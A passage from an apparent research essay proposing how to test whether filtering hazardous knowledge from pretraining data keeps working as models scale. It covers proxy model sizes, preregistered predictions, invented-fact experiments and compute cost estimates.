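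A participant in the same discussion estimated that training a 6B model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. That may be slightly low, since the 15,600 GPU-hours for one of the 6.9B models would cost about $31,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Even so, a frontier developer could easily afford dozens of such runs. Geodesic Research and EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that helped produce the 6.9B models, wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the compute. Frontier developers, which most need this evidence, can therefore produce it far more easily than the organisations that have been most open about their results.

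### A stronger proxy study

A study meant to support a safety case should test the extrapolation from small models to larger ones. Researchers could train filtered and unfiltered models with 100M, 300M, 1B and 3B parameters, then use the results to predict the gap between filtered and unfiltered models at 10B before training the 10B pair. With 20 tokens per parameter, that pair would take about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly as much as one of the 6.9B models, and the smaller pairs would add only about 10%. Comparing the prediction with the 10B results would show whether a curve that fits the small models fails at the larger size. If the researchers also leave the 3B results out of the prediction, they can test a 100-fold extrapolation in compute instead of an 11-fold one.

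Developers should record the prediction publicly before the large runs finish, with a range and a statement of what would count as failure. Otherwise they could choose among several reasonable curves after seeing which one was right. A single success wouldn't prove much. A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time could easily get one prediction right, but would get five independent predictions right only about 3% of the time. Predicting the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on several unrelated subjects would therefore help, although results from the same pair of models aren't fully independent.

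With a real subject, nobody knows exactly how many relevant documents the filter missed, or whether the model learned the answer from a page that nobody labelled. Invented facts would solve this problem. The researchers could make up a harmless microorganism, describe each of its properties in 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 documents, and have the filter miss a known share of them. If they draw the wrong answers on the test from the same list as the right ones, a model that never saw the facts should score at chance. This rules out unnoticed sources and clever guessing. The researchers could also use an invented laboratory procedure to test whether models can combine several facts. But a model might infer real facts from general biology, which it couldn't do with invented ones, so the study should also include a real, harmless subject.

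The researchers also have to decide how many of these documents should get past the filter. Suppose the target would train on 30 trillion tokens, including 6,000 residual documents. A 1B proxy trained on 20 billion tokens would see only four documents at the same rate. If it saw all 6,000, their share of its training data would be 1,500 times larger than in the target's. Neither version matches the target in both the number of documents and their rate, so the study needs both. If knowledge rose with model size while the number of documents stayed fixed, that would show that larger models learn more from the same documents, even as those documents become a smaller share of the corpus. With the rate fixed, the number of documents would grow with the corpus, as it would for a real filter. Comparing the two would keep the researchers from attributing the effect of more residual documents to model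 size.

Finally, they should tune the learning rate and other settings separately for each filtered dataset, as Wang and colleagues did for their targets, because a shared setting might happen to suit one filter better than another. Tuning the 10B models this way would take many expensive runs, so the researchers would probably have to predict the best settings from the smaller models and include the extra uncertainty in their forecast.

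A successful prediction at 10 billion parameters would still leave a roughly 42,000-fold compute gap to Grok 4. A frontier developer could narrow that gap by training two models of about 90 billion parameters, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, using 10²⁴ FLOP each. Together, the two runs would take 0.4% of Grok 4's estimated compute. The developer would still have to extrapolate 500-fold in compute, but if the filter's effect had started to shrink at 90 billion parameters, they would find out before starting the frontier run.
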